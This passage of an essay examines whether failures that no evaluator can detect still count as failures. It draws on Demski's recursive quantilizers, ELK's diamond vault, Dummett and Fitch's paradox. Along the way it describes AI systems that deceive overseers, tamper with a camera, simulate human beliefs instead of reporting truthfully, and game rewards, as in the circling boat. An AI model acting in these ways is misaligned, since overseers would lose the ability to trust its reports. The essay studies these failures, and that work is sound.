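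After enough rounds, another round may not change the distribution of systems. The systems have then reached a *stationary distribution*, meaning that inputs drawn from it produce outputs with the same distribution. A single collection replaces the endless tower of levels, and no level in it stands above the others.

A toy model shows what this depends on. Call each system good or bad, and suppose a new system is good if at least two of its three inputs are. If a share p of the collection is good, the share in the next round is

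3p² − 2p³.

Starting at 60%, the share rises to about 65%, 72% and 80%, and approaches 100%. Starting at 40%, it falls to about 35% and 28%, and approaches zero. Both end points are stationary. The starting points that lead to an end point form its *basin of attraction*, and here the boundary between the two basins is at 50%.

Demski expected many useless or dangerous stationary distributions, and hoped to steer towards a good one by adjusting the initial collection. But he then found that a malicious system in the initial collection could choose harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, so feedback on the final collection would never reach it. People could delete it from the initial collection directly, but no earlier round had selected it, so the overall system would learn nothing about what produces others like it. The first round was therefore beyond correction,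 although the design was supposed to leave no such part.

### A second attempt

A revised design in Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* gives people more control over the starting point. They supply the first safe distribution and a simple value function that takes all their feedback literally. If they object to some behaviour, the first round rules out systems that behave that way, and can also rule out systems that would tolerate it in others. Later rounds may interpret the same feedback more cleverly. No system evaluates itself, because the system that evaluates it comes from a separate branch of the tree.

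Demski then lists reasons to doubt that quantilizers are the right starting point. One is that the risk can accumulate. If every round picks from the top half, the bound on the risk doubles each time, so a risk that starts at one in a million has no useful bound after 20 rounds. He suggests requiring each system to be much safer than the last. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every round, the total stays below 0.2% however many rounds there are. But the earlier systems have to estimate the risk of the later ones, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

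Another reason is that nothing in the procedure corrects a bad choice. In the revised design, either a bad value function or a bad safe distribution spoils the result, so in the toy model the good share falls from p to p² each round. A collection that is 99% good would be about 0.003% good after ten rounds. Demski thinks later systems could correct such errors if the first ones were good enough, but many other value systems may be just as consistent and have basins just as large. Which of them the procedure reaches would then depend largely on the initial distribution.

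### Feedback at high levels

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people could give the feedback Demski's design needs. He thought that people reasoning about abstract questions of method often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. For example, most people can judge whether advice was rude, but few could usefully judge a method for improving methods of learning what counts as rude.

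Demski replied that the system only has to be able to accept feedback at every level. It can extend what it learns at one level to others, because the same machinery handles all of them. If people can't follow anything above the sixth level because they can't keep that many levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had received feedback from people with better memories, to the extent that we would trust such people more. This is a small idealization procedure, and it leaves open which changes to people count as improvements.

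Shah also raised a dilemma about the order of feedback. If early feedback shapes how the system interprets later feedback, an early mistake may become permanent, but if order makes no difference, it's hard to see how the system's interpretation could improve. Demski proposed pooling all the feedback and retraining from scratch whenever something new arrives, though he conceded that this would take far too much computation in practice. Shah still suspected that the first literal reading could lock in a bad interpretation, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

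They also disagreed about how much a method has to achieve. Shah would accept a fixed way of interpreting people that works for systems well beyond human ability, as long as developers can notice when it stops working and replace it. One common approach is to assume that people usually choose what they prefer and seldom make big mistakes. Demski objected that this assumption fails wherever mistakes are the norm. If most people fall for a trick question, a system using the assumption will conclude that they prefer the wrong answer.

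"Complete Feedback", a 2024 post that Demski includes in the same series, returns to the idea that no part of a system should be out of reach. Suppose a system learns only from rewards and comes to believe that "good" means whatever people will reward. This belief correctly predicts every reward, even those the system gets by manipulating people, so no reward can count against it. *Complete feedback* would let a trainer criticise the belief itself. Demski imagines this as a betting market that sets the system's beliefs. The trainer can add any trader to the market, including one that cancels another trader's bets.

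He considers this necessary for safety but far from sufficient. The system also needs a notion of *legitimate* feedback, so that it doesn't count approval it got through manipulation. But a system with a mistaken notion of legitimacy might dismiss the feedback that would correct it. Demski left open how to prevent this without giving the system a reason to manipulate people. A commenter added that training constantly pushes a system's beliefs towards accurate prediction, so the system may find ways around a correction that makes its predictions worse.

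### Proxy failure without true values

Steiner, who denies that people have "True Values", tries to describe proxy failure in terms of how we interpret each other. In one of his examples, trainers gave dolphins a fish for every piece of rubbish they removed from a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. Anyone who hears the story assumes the trainers wanted a clean pool. Steiner thinks we assume this because it's a simple idea that predicts much of what the trainers do.

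He calls a preference *competent* if modelling a person as having it is very useful for predicting them across many situations. One possible measure is the number of bits the model saves in recording the person's choices, minus the number needed to describe the model. Suppose a shopper chooses between one banana and two on 100 occasions. Without a model, recording the choices takes 100 bits, one for each choice. If "prefers two" is right 95% of the time, the record takes only about 29 bits, a saving of 71. If describing the preference takes 20 bits, the net saving is 51 bits. If the shopper takes two bananas only 55% of the time, the model saves less than one bit, which is less than the 20 needed to describe it.

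Proxy failure can then mean that optimization violates a competent preference, as long as no other competent preference conflicts with that preference. This definition works well for bridge design D2. Modelling the citizens as wanting safe bridges predicts their inspections, budgets and anger after a collapse. D2 isn't as safe as they want, although nobody knows it. The panel's verdict can therefore be wrong under this definition even without a stronger evaluator, but only because there is a fact about the steel that the verdict can get wrong.

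It copes less well with outputs that people aren't competent to judge. If an AI system produces moral advice so strange that people's reactions depend on how the question is worded, those people have no competent preference against it. Steiner still thinks something has gone wrong, which he explains with *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how others should interpret us and settle our conflicts. In his *New year, new research agenda post*, he aims to model people in a way that includes how they want others to model them.

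For example, suppose a system has ten reasonable models of what you like to eat. Nine rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is about 102, so a system that averages will serve the meal. Averaging would make sense if one of the models were true and the system didn't know which. Steiner doesn't think any of them is true, so the system may give more weight to the pessimistic models, and he expects people to prefer this. On this view, proxy failure means an outcome is excellent by one reasonable model of a person and bad by the others.

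Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* accepts that this is self-referential, since the system has to use a model of people to learn how they want it to model them. Steiner holds that we can want an AI to reason about us in a certain way without any deep justification. He also denies that an indescribable paradise is hidden where all the models disagree. He thinks the whole idea of human preferences stops working there. On this view, no one loses anything by forgoing galaxy Joe's world of flickering lights, but the argument doesn't help someone who already suspects that galaxy Joe knows better. One commenter pointed out that if AI keeps inventing new technology, every available future may be unlike the past.

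Steiner admits that his plan ran into trouble with the easiest cases, where he finds it hard not to sound as if he is talking about objective values. For example, OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the boat went round in circles collecting bonuses, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. He could fairly reply that every reasonable model agrees about the burning boat, so talk of what the programmers "really" wanted is harmless shorthand. But that reply depends heavily on which models count as "reasonable". He excludes models that treat a person as a mere physical system, for instance, because they would imply that people want whatever they do.

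### Stepwise endorsement

If no judge is final, perhaps each judge can approve the next. Under *stepwise endorsement*, a change counts as an improvement if the judge before the change approves of it. Galaxy Joe is alarming partly because he arrives all at once. If Carlsmith could grow towards him in a thousand small steps, and approved of each one in advance, he might seem to have no reason to object.

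A hypothetical case shows how this can go wrong. An advice program gives honesty a weight between 0 (it says whatever comforts people) and 1 (it tells the truth however much it hurts). Version 0 has a weight of 0.9 and a skill of zero. Each upgrade adds one point of skill, such as better medical knowledge, and lowers the weight by 0.05. Every version values skill but dislikes values unlike its own, and it scores any version as

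skill − 100 × (difference in honesty weight)².

| Version | Honesty weight | Gain, as judged by the version before | Gain over version 0, as judged by version 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +0.75 | −8 |
| 16 | 0.10 | +0.75 | −48 |

Each version approves the next because it adds a full point for the extra skill and subtracts only a quarter of a point for the change in values. But version 0 would reject every version after the fourth. Version 16, which tells dying patients that they look well, scores itself at 16 and version 0 at −64.

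Small changes add up like this only if they go in the same direction. If each upgrade were equally likely to raise or lower the weight, the changes would mostly cancel, and version 0 would on average still accept version 16. Steady pressure, such as users giving higher ratings to comforting answers, makes the drift dangerous. A commenter under *Recursive Quantilizers II* compared the general problem to evolution, where an organism can't change much in one generation but its descendants can become almost anything.

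One remedy is to have version 0 approve every later version as well. This stops the drift but makes version 0 the highest evaluator. If version 0 was too blunt to begin with, the program can't learn much tact. Yudkowsky's Last Judge had the same weakness.

Version 0 could also look ahead. If it knows that each version will approve the next until version 16, accepting version 1 means accepting version 16. Because it can't trust version 1 to stop, it should then refuse an upgrade that is good in itself. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* studies this kind of problem and the conditions under which one intelligence can trust another. A set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties will preserve them whenever they modify themselves or choose successors.

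Earlier work on tiling required an agent to prove that its successor would act well. This was difficult because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic positive results for agents that instead choose whatever they expect to be best on average. According to his profile at the research programme MATS (*Abram Demski*), Demski is now modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one learner and AI progress as another, and asking when the first should trust the second.

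If the program's weight on honesty tiled, version 16 would have 16 points of skill and still have a weight of 0.9, and version 0 would rate it highly. But tiling preserves bad properties as reliably as good ones. A property that tiles is in effect exempt from correction, so the program's designers need to get it right at the start.

### Starting points and learning rules

Demski argues that a system could do without an authority at the top. If anyone could say what a better system would do differently, they could tell this one, and it would take the criticism into account. Nobody could then describe a better system, and this would follow from how the system works, without anyone having to certify it. This is an attractive substitute for a highest evaluator, but it doesn't deal with flaws that nobody can put into words. It also assumes that the system will interpret a criticism as the critic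 meant it. A system that interprets people badly may accept a criticism and make the wrong change.

Jérémy similarly argues that the conclusions of any system that judges its own methods depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and that nothing guarantees all such systems would reach the same ones. Giovanni's equilibrium depended on how firmly he held his beliefs beforehand. Steiner grants that a value learner's conclusions depend on its starting point, and that somebody has to tell it to study humans, since it might otherwise study evolution's "goals".

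I think these views therefore move the top into a starting point and a rule for learning from it.

That is still worth doing, because a starting point doesn't need to be right, whereas the highest evaluator's mistakes go uncorrected. In the toy model with three inputs, a collection that starts 60% good ends up the same as one that starts 90% good, so many initial mistakes disappear. The corrected mathematics benchmark is a modest real example, since its answer key was faulty at first but the people correcting it still had what they needed to improve it.

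But a collection that starts at 49% also settles into approving of itself just as completely. Finding out which side of the boundary it started on requires knowing which systems were good, which again requires access to the target. People can at least run the process from several starting points and compare the results. If the results differ on a question with one right answer, some of the starting points were bad. If they all agree, the choice among those starting points made no difference, but all of them may lie in the same bad basin.

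## Whether a failure nobody could detect is still a failure

If every process that people could run ended in the same bad basin, everyone would approve of the result and nobody would call it bad. There are three main answers to whether it would be bad all the same:

- The *factual answer* is yes. Success is a fact about the world, so an output fails if it misses its target, whatever anyone thinks of it.
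- The *verdict answer* is no. An output fails only if some evaluator actually rejects it.
- The *idealized answer* is yes, but only if an idealized evaluator, who has every relevant fact and makes no errors of reasoning, would reject the result.

The table applies these answers to an output that misses its target, at each of the four grades of undetectability.

| Grade | Factual answer | Verdict answer | Idealized answer |
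|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet detected | Failure | Failure once somebody rejects it | Failure |
| Beyond present evaluators | Failure | Failure only if a better evaluator comes along and rejects it | Failure |
| Beyond any feasible evaluator | Failure | Not a failure | Failure |
| Beyond even an idealized evaluator | Failure | Not a failure | Not a failure |

The verdict answer makes the timing of a failure strange. It implies that the design of the I-35W bridge became a failure only when the bridge collapsed in 2007, because nobody had rejected the design before then. If Minnesota had replaced the bridge in 2006 without examining the plates, the design would have permanently counted as a success, even though the plates would have been just as thin.

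The factual and idealized answers differ only in the last row. But an idealized judge would reject the I-35W design because its plates were too thin, so for bridges the idealized answer depends on the factual one.

### A stolen diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault, and the owner watches through a camera. For each plan the system considers, a predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast video people like. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond, and people would approve of the video.

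The predictor seems to have the information that the people lack, because it couldn't forecast a tampered camera's picture without somehow predicting the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added part of the system that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking.

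The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple situations where people know the right answer. This might produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, but they couldn't rule out the human simulator.

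Suppose people label 10,000 training questions and get them all right. Both reporters score 10,000, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. If people instead get 20 wrong because they always mistake a certain kind of glass for diamond, the human simulator copies their errors and still scores 10,000, while the direct translator scores 9,980.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it matches the world, and *honest* if it is the one the AI system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that selects systems only by their performance in training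 may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The second theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It doesn't cover methods that look inside the system or have some other way of favouring honest answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

The verdict answer makes it hard to say what is wrong with the human simulator. It tells the owner that the diamond is safe, the owner believes it, and nobody rejects the report. Friedl and colleagues have to distinguish what is true from what the evaluator would believe in order to state the problem. The owner wanted a diamond in the vault and doesn't have one, which seems enough to make the vault a failure.

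The theft as described belongs to the mildest grade, because the owner could open the vault and test the stone. But suppose the thief burns the diamond, turning it into carbon dioxide, and an earthquake then buries the vault. No feasible evaluator could find out what happened, but it would be odd to say that the earthquake had made the vault a success.

### Hidden facts and doubtful values

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to their brain, would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected many people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not just experience doing them.

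Suppose Dana has plugged into the machine and forgotten about it, and the last technician who knew has died. She has written no novel, and nobody is left who knows that. The machine failed if the target was a novel and succeeded if the target was an enjoyable life. But the fact that the novel doesn't exist doesn't settle which target matters for Dana's good.

The idealized answer would leave this to a fully informed Dana, but her verdict depends on how she gets her information. *On the limits of idealized values* considers the possibility that people who try such a machine regularly come to see time in it as the highest good, because it rewards their brains so strongly. A Dana who has tried the machine might then approve of her life in the tank, while a Dana who has only read about it might be horrified. Carlsmith asks whether the experience would distort her values or show her something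 she had been missing.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) considers a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but treat him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. Nagel thinks something bad has happened to him anyway. In his view, betrayal is bad whether or not the victim discovers it, and that is why discovering it makes people unhappy.

A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter to how well someone's life goes, would agree with Nagel that the friends betrayed the man but deny that this made his life worse. The friends know what they did, so somebody has detected the betrayal, but neither Nagel nor the hedonist would change their view if the friends all died without telling anyone.

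The man can say in advance that he wants his friends to be loyal even if he would never find out that they weren't. The diamond's owner can say that she wants the diamond and not just a picture of it. Both already have the standards to recognize the failure, so they would only need to learn the hidden fact, without first improving their judgment.

This doesn't work for a future whose worth no human could assess, such as galaxy Joe's world of flickering lights. Even with a complete physical description of that world, Carlsmith wouldn't know whether to want it. In a less exotic example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts that humans don't yet have. The factual answer would then require a fact about value that people still wouldn't know after learning all the ordinary facts.

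Sometimes the facts are hard to describe in human terms. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, using parts that look identical, people can argue about whether it's still the same chair. But as Christiano and colleagues point out, it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

They also imagine people who believe that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because "miasma" refers, however badly, to something real that makes guests fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI shouldn't blame miasma. Christiano and colleagues limit their project to *narrow* questions, such as "Is the diamond gone?", which already mean something to the person asking and have a clear answer for anyone who understood what was happening. This excludes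 questions like "Is this strange future good?"

### Dummett on Jones's courage

The British philosopher Michael Dummett questioned whether any truth could lie beyond all possible evidence. He called the opposing view *realism*. On a realist theory of meaning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains, every sentence is definitely true or false, even if we have no means of discovering which. His case against it runs roughly as follows:

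1. To understand a sentence is to know what would make it true.
2. People learn this, and show that they have learned it, by using the sentence in response to evidence.
3. If a sentence could be true without any possible evidence, nobody could learn or show that they understood what its truth would then consist in.
4. So a sentence can be true only if people could, at least in principle, recognise that it is.

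In his 1959 paper *Truth*, Dummett discusses Jones, a man who died without ever facing danger. "Jones was brave" seems to mean that he would have acted bravely if he had been in danger. Suppose that nothing anyone could learn about his life bears on how he would have acted. A realist will insist that he was still either brave or not. Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* (2017) suggests that the realist might have in mind an unknown fact about Jones's brain or a fact about other possible worlds. On that reading, Dummett's paper only raises the question, and ends by describing an alternative view of reality as "something that comes into existence as we probe".

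Dummett questions our right to assume that Jones must have been either brave or not brave, but he doesn't conclude that Jones wasn't brave. Similarly, his argument implies that we shouldn't assume that an output nobody could reject must have either succeeded or failed. It doesn't imply that the output succeeded, so it is more cautious than the verdict answer, which implies that the output didn't fail.

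Dummett's followers usually ask what people could recognise in principle, not what they can still find out. Someone could have tested the steel from bridge D2 before the city melted it down, so Dummett's followers can accept that D2 had a flaw even though no feasible evaluator can now discover it.

*A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”* gives the realist's natural reply. Being brave causes people to behave bravely, which is why their behaviour is good evidence of bravery. Someone who never faces danger never produces that evidence but may still be brave. Realists can also reject step 3. People learn the word "diamond" from stones they can examine, and they don't need a new meaning for it when someone locks a stone away. Dummett's followers can answer that this assumes the meaning carries over to cases nobody could check, which is what they doubt.

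Their doubt is hard to share when it is applied to physical objects. Friedl and colleagues use the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from that position. Neptune had been affecting Uranus all along, and would have continued to even if nobody had ever built a telescope.

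The realist reply is weaker when it's unclear what the hidden fact would be. Suppose a company retires an advice program before any user has asked it a question where a comforting lie would have earned a higher rating. If the company kept a copy, engineers can find out whether it would have lied. They can't without a copy, but the program was a definite list of numbers and instructions, and running it would have given some result. Jones's courage may have been less definite, since it might have depended on whether he had slept well or his friends were watching. Nobody has identified anything that the goodness of galaxy Joe's world would cause, apart from galaxy Joe's approval.

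### If every truth can be known

People who accept Dummett's conclusion might express it as the principle that every truth can be known. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that this principle has an absurd consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the full proof. Let Kp mean that someone knows p at some time. The proof assumes that anyone who knows "p and q" knows both parts, and that people can know only what is true.

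1. Suppose that for every truth p, it is possible that Kp.
2. Suppose also that q is true but nobody ever knows it. Then "q and not Kq" is true.
3. By step 1, it is possible for someone to know "q and not Kq".
4. Anyone who knew this would know q, so Kq would be true. They would also know "not Kq", so Kq would be false.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody could possibly know "q and not Kq", and step 3 is false.
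6. Therefore, if every truth can be known, there is no truth that nobody ever knows. In other words, every truth is known.

The statement "The diamond is gone and nobody ever finds out" could well be true, but nobody could know it, because finding out would make the second half false. The same goes for "This failed and nobody ever detects it". So if every truth about failure could be known, someone would eventually detect every failure. Since people surely never detect some failures, there are truths about failure that nobody can know.

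Fitch's proof doesn't, however, show that any failure is undetectable. The owner could have opened the vault and learned that the diamond was gone, but she couldn't have learned both that it was gone and that nobody would ever know. So someone can still hold that every failure could have been detected, as long as they don't apply the principle to combined statements like that one.

Neil Tennant and Dummett proposed different restrictions of this kind. Tennant applied the principle only to *Cartesian* statements, which someone could know without contradiction. "The diamond is gone" is Cartesian, but "The diamond is gone and nobody ever finds out" isn't. In 2001, Dummett instead applied the principle to *basic* statements, which have no logical parts such as "and" or "not", and built up the truth of complex statements from those. On his version, someone could have known that the diamond was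 gone, but nobody ever did. He thought this was exactly what a believer in unnoticed truths would want to say.

Tennant (2002), in *Victor Vanquished*, objects that Dummett gives up too much. Engineers could know that "every rivet in this bridge is sound" by checking all the rivets, but the statement isn't basic because it contains the word "every". Dummett's principle directly requires only the simplest statements about each rivet to be knowable if true, while Tennant's also requires this of the statement about all of them. Tennant adds that Dummett's restriction weakens the case against the standard assumption that every statement is true or false, since that case relied on complex truths being knowable too.

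Critics have complained that Tennant's own restriction has no motive except to avoid the paradox. He answers that realists and their opponents disagree about whether a truth can be unknowable because of its subject matter, not because of its logical form. This seems right about undetectable failure too, since nobody's worry about D2 depends on a trick with the word "knows".

Timothy Williamson tried to revive the paradox without breaking Tennant's rule. He imagines that a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it is there, and he lets n be the number of books on his desk. He then considers the statement "The pottery is there, and if anyone ever knows that, n is even". Because nobody ever knows about the pottery, this statement is true, and so is the same statement with "odd" in place of "even". If people could know each of them, n would have to be both even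 and odd. Tennant replies that if n is 13, knowing the first statement would imply that 13 is even, so the statement isn't Cartesian. They continued the argument in later papers.

Others keep the principle unrestricted and change the logic. In *intuitionistic logic*, showing that a statement can't be false doesn't prove it true. Its supporters can therefore accept that there is no unknown truth without accepting that every truth is known. They still have to accept, however, that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. This might be acceptable in mathematics, if a mathematical statement is true only when people can prove it. But it also implies that if nobody ever knows the diamond is gone, it isn't gone, which is much harder to believe.

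Fitch was defending a theory of value, not trying to refute anyone's theory of truth. On this theory, roughly, something is valuable to a person if knowing some truth would make them desire it. If nobody could possibly know that truth, the thing's value depends on what someone would want in an impossible situation, and the theory becomes trivial. Fitch therefore limited the theory to truths that people can know.

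The idealized answer has a similar problem. A judge who knows every fact would have to know that the diamond is gone and nobody ever finds out, but if the judge counts as somebody, the judge's knowing this would make it false. Dorothy Edgington's 1985 response to Fitch suggests a solution, which is that someone in one situation can know things about another. For example, a person watching a card game may know that John has the best hand and that no player knows it. The idealized judge would likewise know about our world from outside it.

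Williamson objected that a merely possible thinker has no causal connection with the actual world, so it's unclear how their thoughts could be about our world in particular. This may not matter much for the idealized answer, because the judge only has to assess a complete description of what happened and would presumably reach the same verdict about any world that fitted it.

### When the hidden divergence could be a gain

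The examples so far assume that people know which target a hidden fact would violate. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questions a related assumption, that maximizing a proxy U instead of the target V will eventually make V fall. It is a tautology that people who maximize U will almost certainly get less of V than they could have. But it doesn't follow that V will fall, and for some targets it rises instead.

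Armstrong constructs such a target by defining V′ = 2U − V. In ordinary circumstances U and V are about equal, so V′ is about equal to them too. They come apart under heavy optimization, as in this made-up example:

| Proxy U | Target V | Alternative target V′ = 2U − V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 20 | 5 | 35 |

As U rises from 10 to 20, V falls from 10 to 5, which is an ordinary proxy failure. But V′ rises from 10 to 35, so judged by V′, the optimization did even better than the proxy indicates. If all of people's choices and approvals came from the first two rows, they fit V and V′ equally well. It's then unclear what makes the last row a loss.

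One reply is that V is simpler than V′. A commenter suggested letting U be GDP and V be human flourishing, so that V′ is "twice GDP minus human flourishing". V′ then looks like an artificial addition to a more natural goal. If we halve our confidence in a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, ten more bits would make V′ about a thousand times less likely than V.

Armstrong answered that V and V′ are symmetric, because V also equals 2U − V′. Someone who started with V′ would regard V as the artificial one. Both are hard to define, but once one is defined, the other takes little extra work, because U is assumed to be easy to define. He concluded that if people expect V to fall, they must know something specific about human values.

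The symmetry doesn't fully answer the commenter's point, since one of the two targets may still have a shorter description. But it's unclear why a shorter description should make a target the right one. In science, people can test whether simpler theories predict better. Here the two targets fit all the evidence equally well, so there is nothing to test unless some independent fact makes one of them right.

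Another commenter argued that a correlation usually breaks down far outside familiar circumstances unless there is a good reason for it to hold. GDP and flourishing have gone together so far, but this alone is no reason to expect them to do so in extreme cases. V′, however, must stay related to GDP because GDP is part of its definition. A third commenter compared V′ to a bullseye drawn after the shot. If a rifle's sights are slightly off, someone can always describe a distorted target that the shot would have hit perfectly, even though nobody was aiming at it.

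These replies help explain why proxies usually fail in the ordinary way. But they assume that people were aiming at something like flourishing, and Armstrong's puzzle raises the question of what makes that true. Less artificial examples also support his view. If the true goal is average welfare and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person, raising the proxy without limit must also raise the average without limit.

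For most practical targets, people can break the tie by considering cases they haven't met. Let U be 1 if the camera shows a diamond, and V be 1 if the diamond is there. Let V′ be 1 if the diamond is safe and visible, and 2 if a thief has taken it and the camera still shows it. V′ is the owner's target only if she prefers a well-hidden theft to a safe diamond, and she can tell us that she doesn't. People can also say whether they would want an enormous GDP if everyone were miserable.

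They can't do this with a future they are unable to assess, because they have no response to a description of it. On the factual answer, either V or V′ may still be the right target, though no evidence will reveal which. On the idealized answer, the choice is left to improved judges, who may disagree if they improved in different ways. On the verdict answer, which is most plausible in this kind of case, nothing has been lost.

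### Acting on failures nobody can detect

A practical objection to the factual answer is that people may believe in undetectable failures, but the belief can't guide their actions. If no possible evidence distinguishes D1 from D2, an engineer who cares about the difference will make the same choices as one who doesn't.

But people can have evidence about how an output was produced even if they can't find anything wrong with it. Suppose an AI system searched a million plans for the one with the most reassuring video. The owner then has a reason to distrust the video that she wouldn't have if a guard had locked the door. Christiano and colleagues note that a tampered scene looks normal only because someone went to extra trouble to make it look that way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes later work on distinguishing a diamond that the AI system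 predicts will stay in the vault from one that will only appear to.

Such evidence is enough to estimate an *expected loss*, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a city has dismantled 1,000 old bridges designed by engineers and 1,000 designed by an optimizer. All had passed inspection, but 2 of the engineers' bridges and 20 of the optimizer's had a hidden flaw. Each flaw adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a collapse, which would cost £1 billion, so a flaw has an expected cost of £1 million. For a new bridge that nobody will ever dismantle, the expected loss is £2,000 with an engineer's design and £20,000 with an optimizer's. The city should be willing to pay up to £18,000 more for the engineer's design, although it will never learn whether it avoided a flaw.

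This works if the bridges that nobody can examine are like the ones people have examined. That's a reasonable assumption if the same physics and design methods apply to both, but it would be a poor one if the optimizer learned to produce the flaws that dismantling doesn't reveal.

The city could also limit how hard it optimizes, for example by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best designs instead of taking the top one. If V and U agree up to a score of 10, stopping there avoids the later fall in V. But if the target might be V′, stopping might also give up gains. The average of V and 2U − V is always U, so someone who considered V and V′ equally likely would expect to do best by maximizing U without limit. In the table, moving from U = 10 to U = 20 gives an expected value of 5p + 35(1 − p), where p is the probability that V is the target. This is lower than the 10 from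 stopping only if p is more than five-sixths. So a limit makes sense only if the city is especially averse to losses or has good reason to think that V is the target.

These replies answer the objection well for failures that events will reveal and for those beyond present evaluators. People can compare methods by their past results, invest in better evaluators and avoid steps they couldn't reverse. The replies also work for many failures beyond any feasible evaluator, like D2, because people have learned about similar flaws in other bridges. They don't work if the hidden failures have nothing in common with any that people have found.

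People may be able to counter manipulation, though failures that even an idealized evaluator would miss are harder to address. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement designed so well that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer has reflected on the decision and can find nothing wrong with how they reached it. But suppose they would have been equally happy beforehand to watch any of 1,000 advertisements, and that after 999 of them they would have thought the paperclips a waste. Christiano and colleagues propose giving weight to all these possible selves, most of whom reject the outcome, so nobody has to identify the manipulation.

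Christiano and colleagues recognise that averaging can go wrong. If people slowly lose their minds in most possible atmospheres, the average verdict would mostly reflect the views of insane people. They would therefore also give weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. The method still relies on some possible selves having escaped the manipulation, so it would fail if every advertisement led to paperclips.

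Christiano and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could keep people safe and leave the hardest questions to their later selves. Each person would choose whom to trust with the next stage, usually themselves a day later, by checking simple things such as whether that person had eaten. People later in the chain might eventually understand things that the first ones couldn't. Small errors could still add up, but they point out that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

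None of this helps with a failure that every possible self would endorse after any amount of reflection. There would be no record of similar failures to learn from and no dissenting judge to consult. A woman might still refuse to break her promise to a dying friend, even if she believed that every idealized version of her would break it. According to the factual answer, she could be right, but she would have no evidence that her present judgment was better than theirs.
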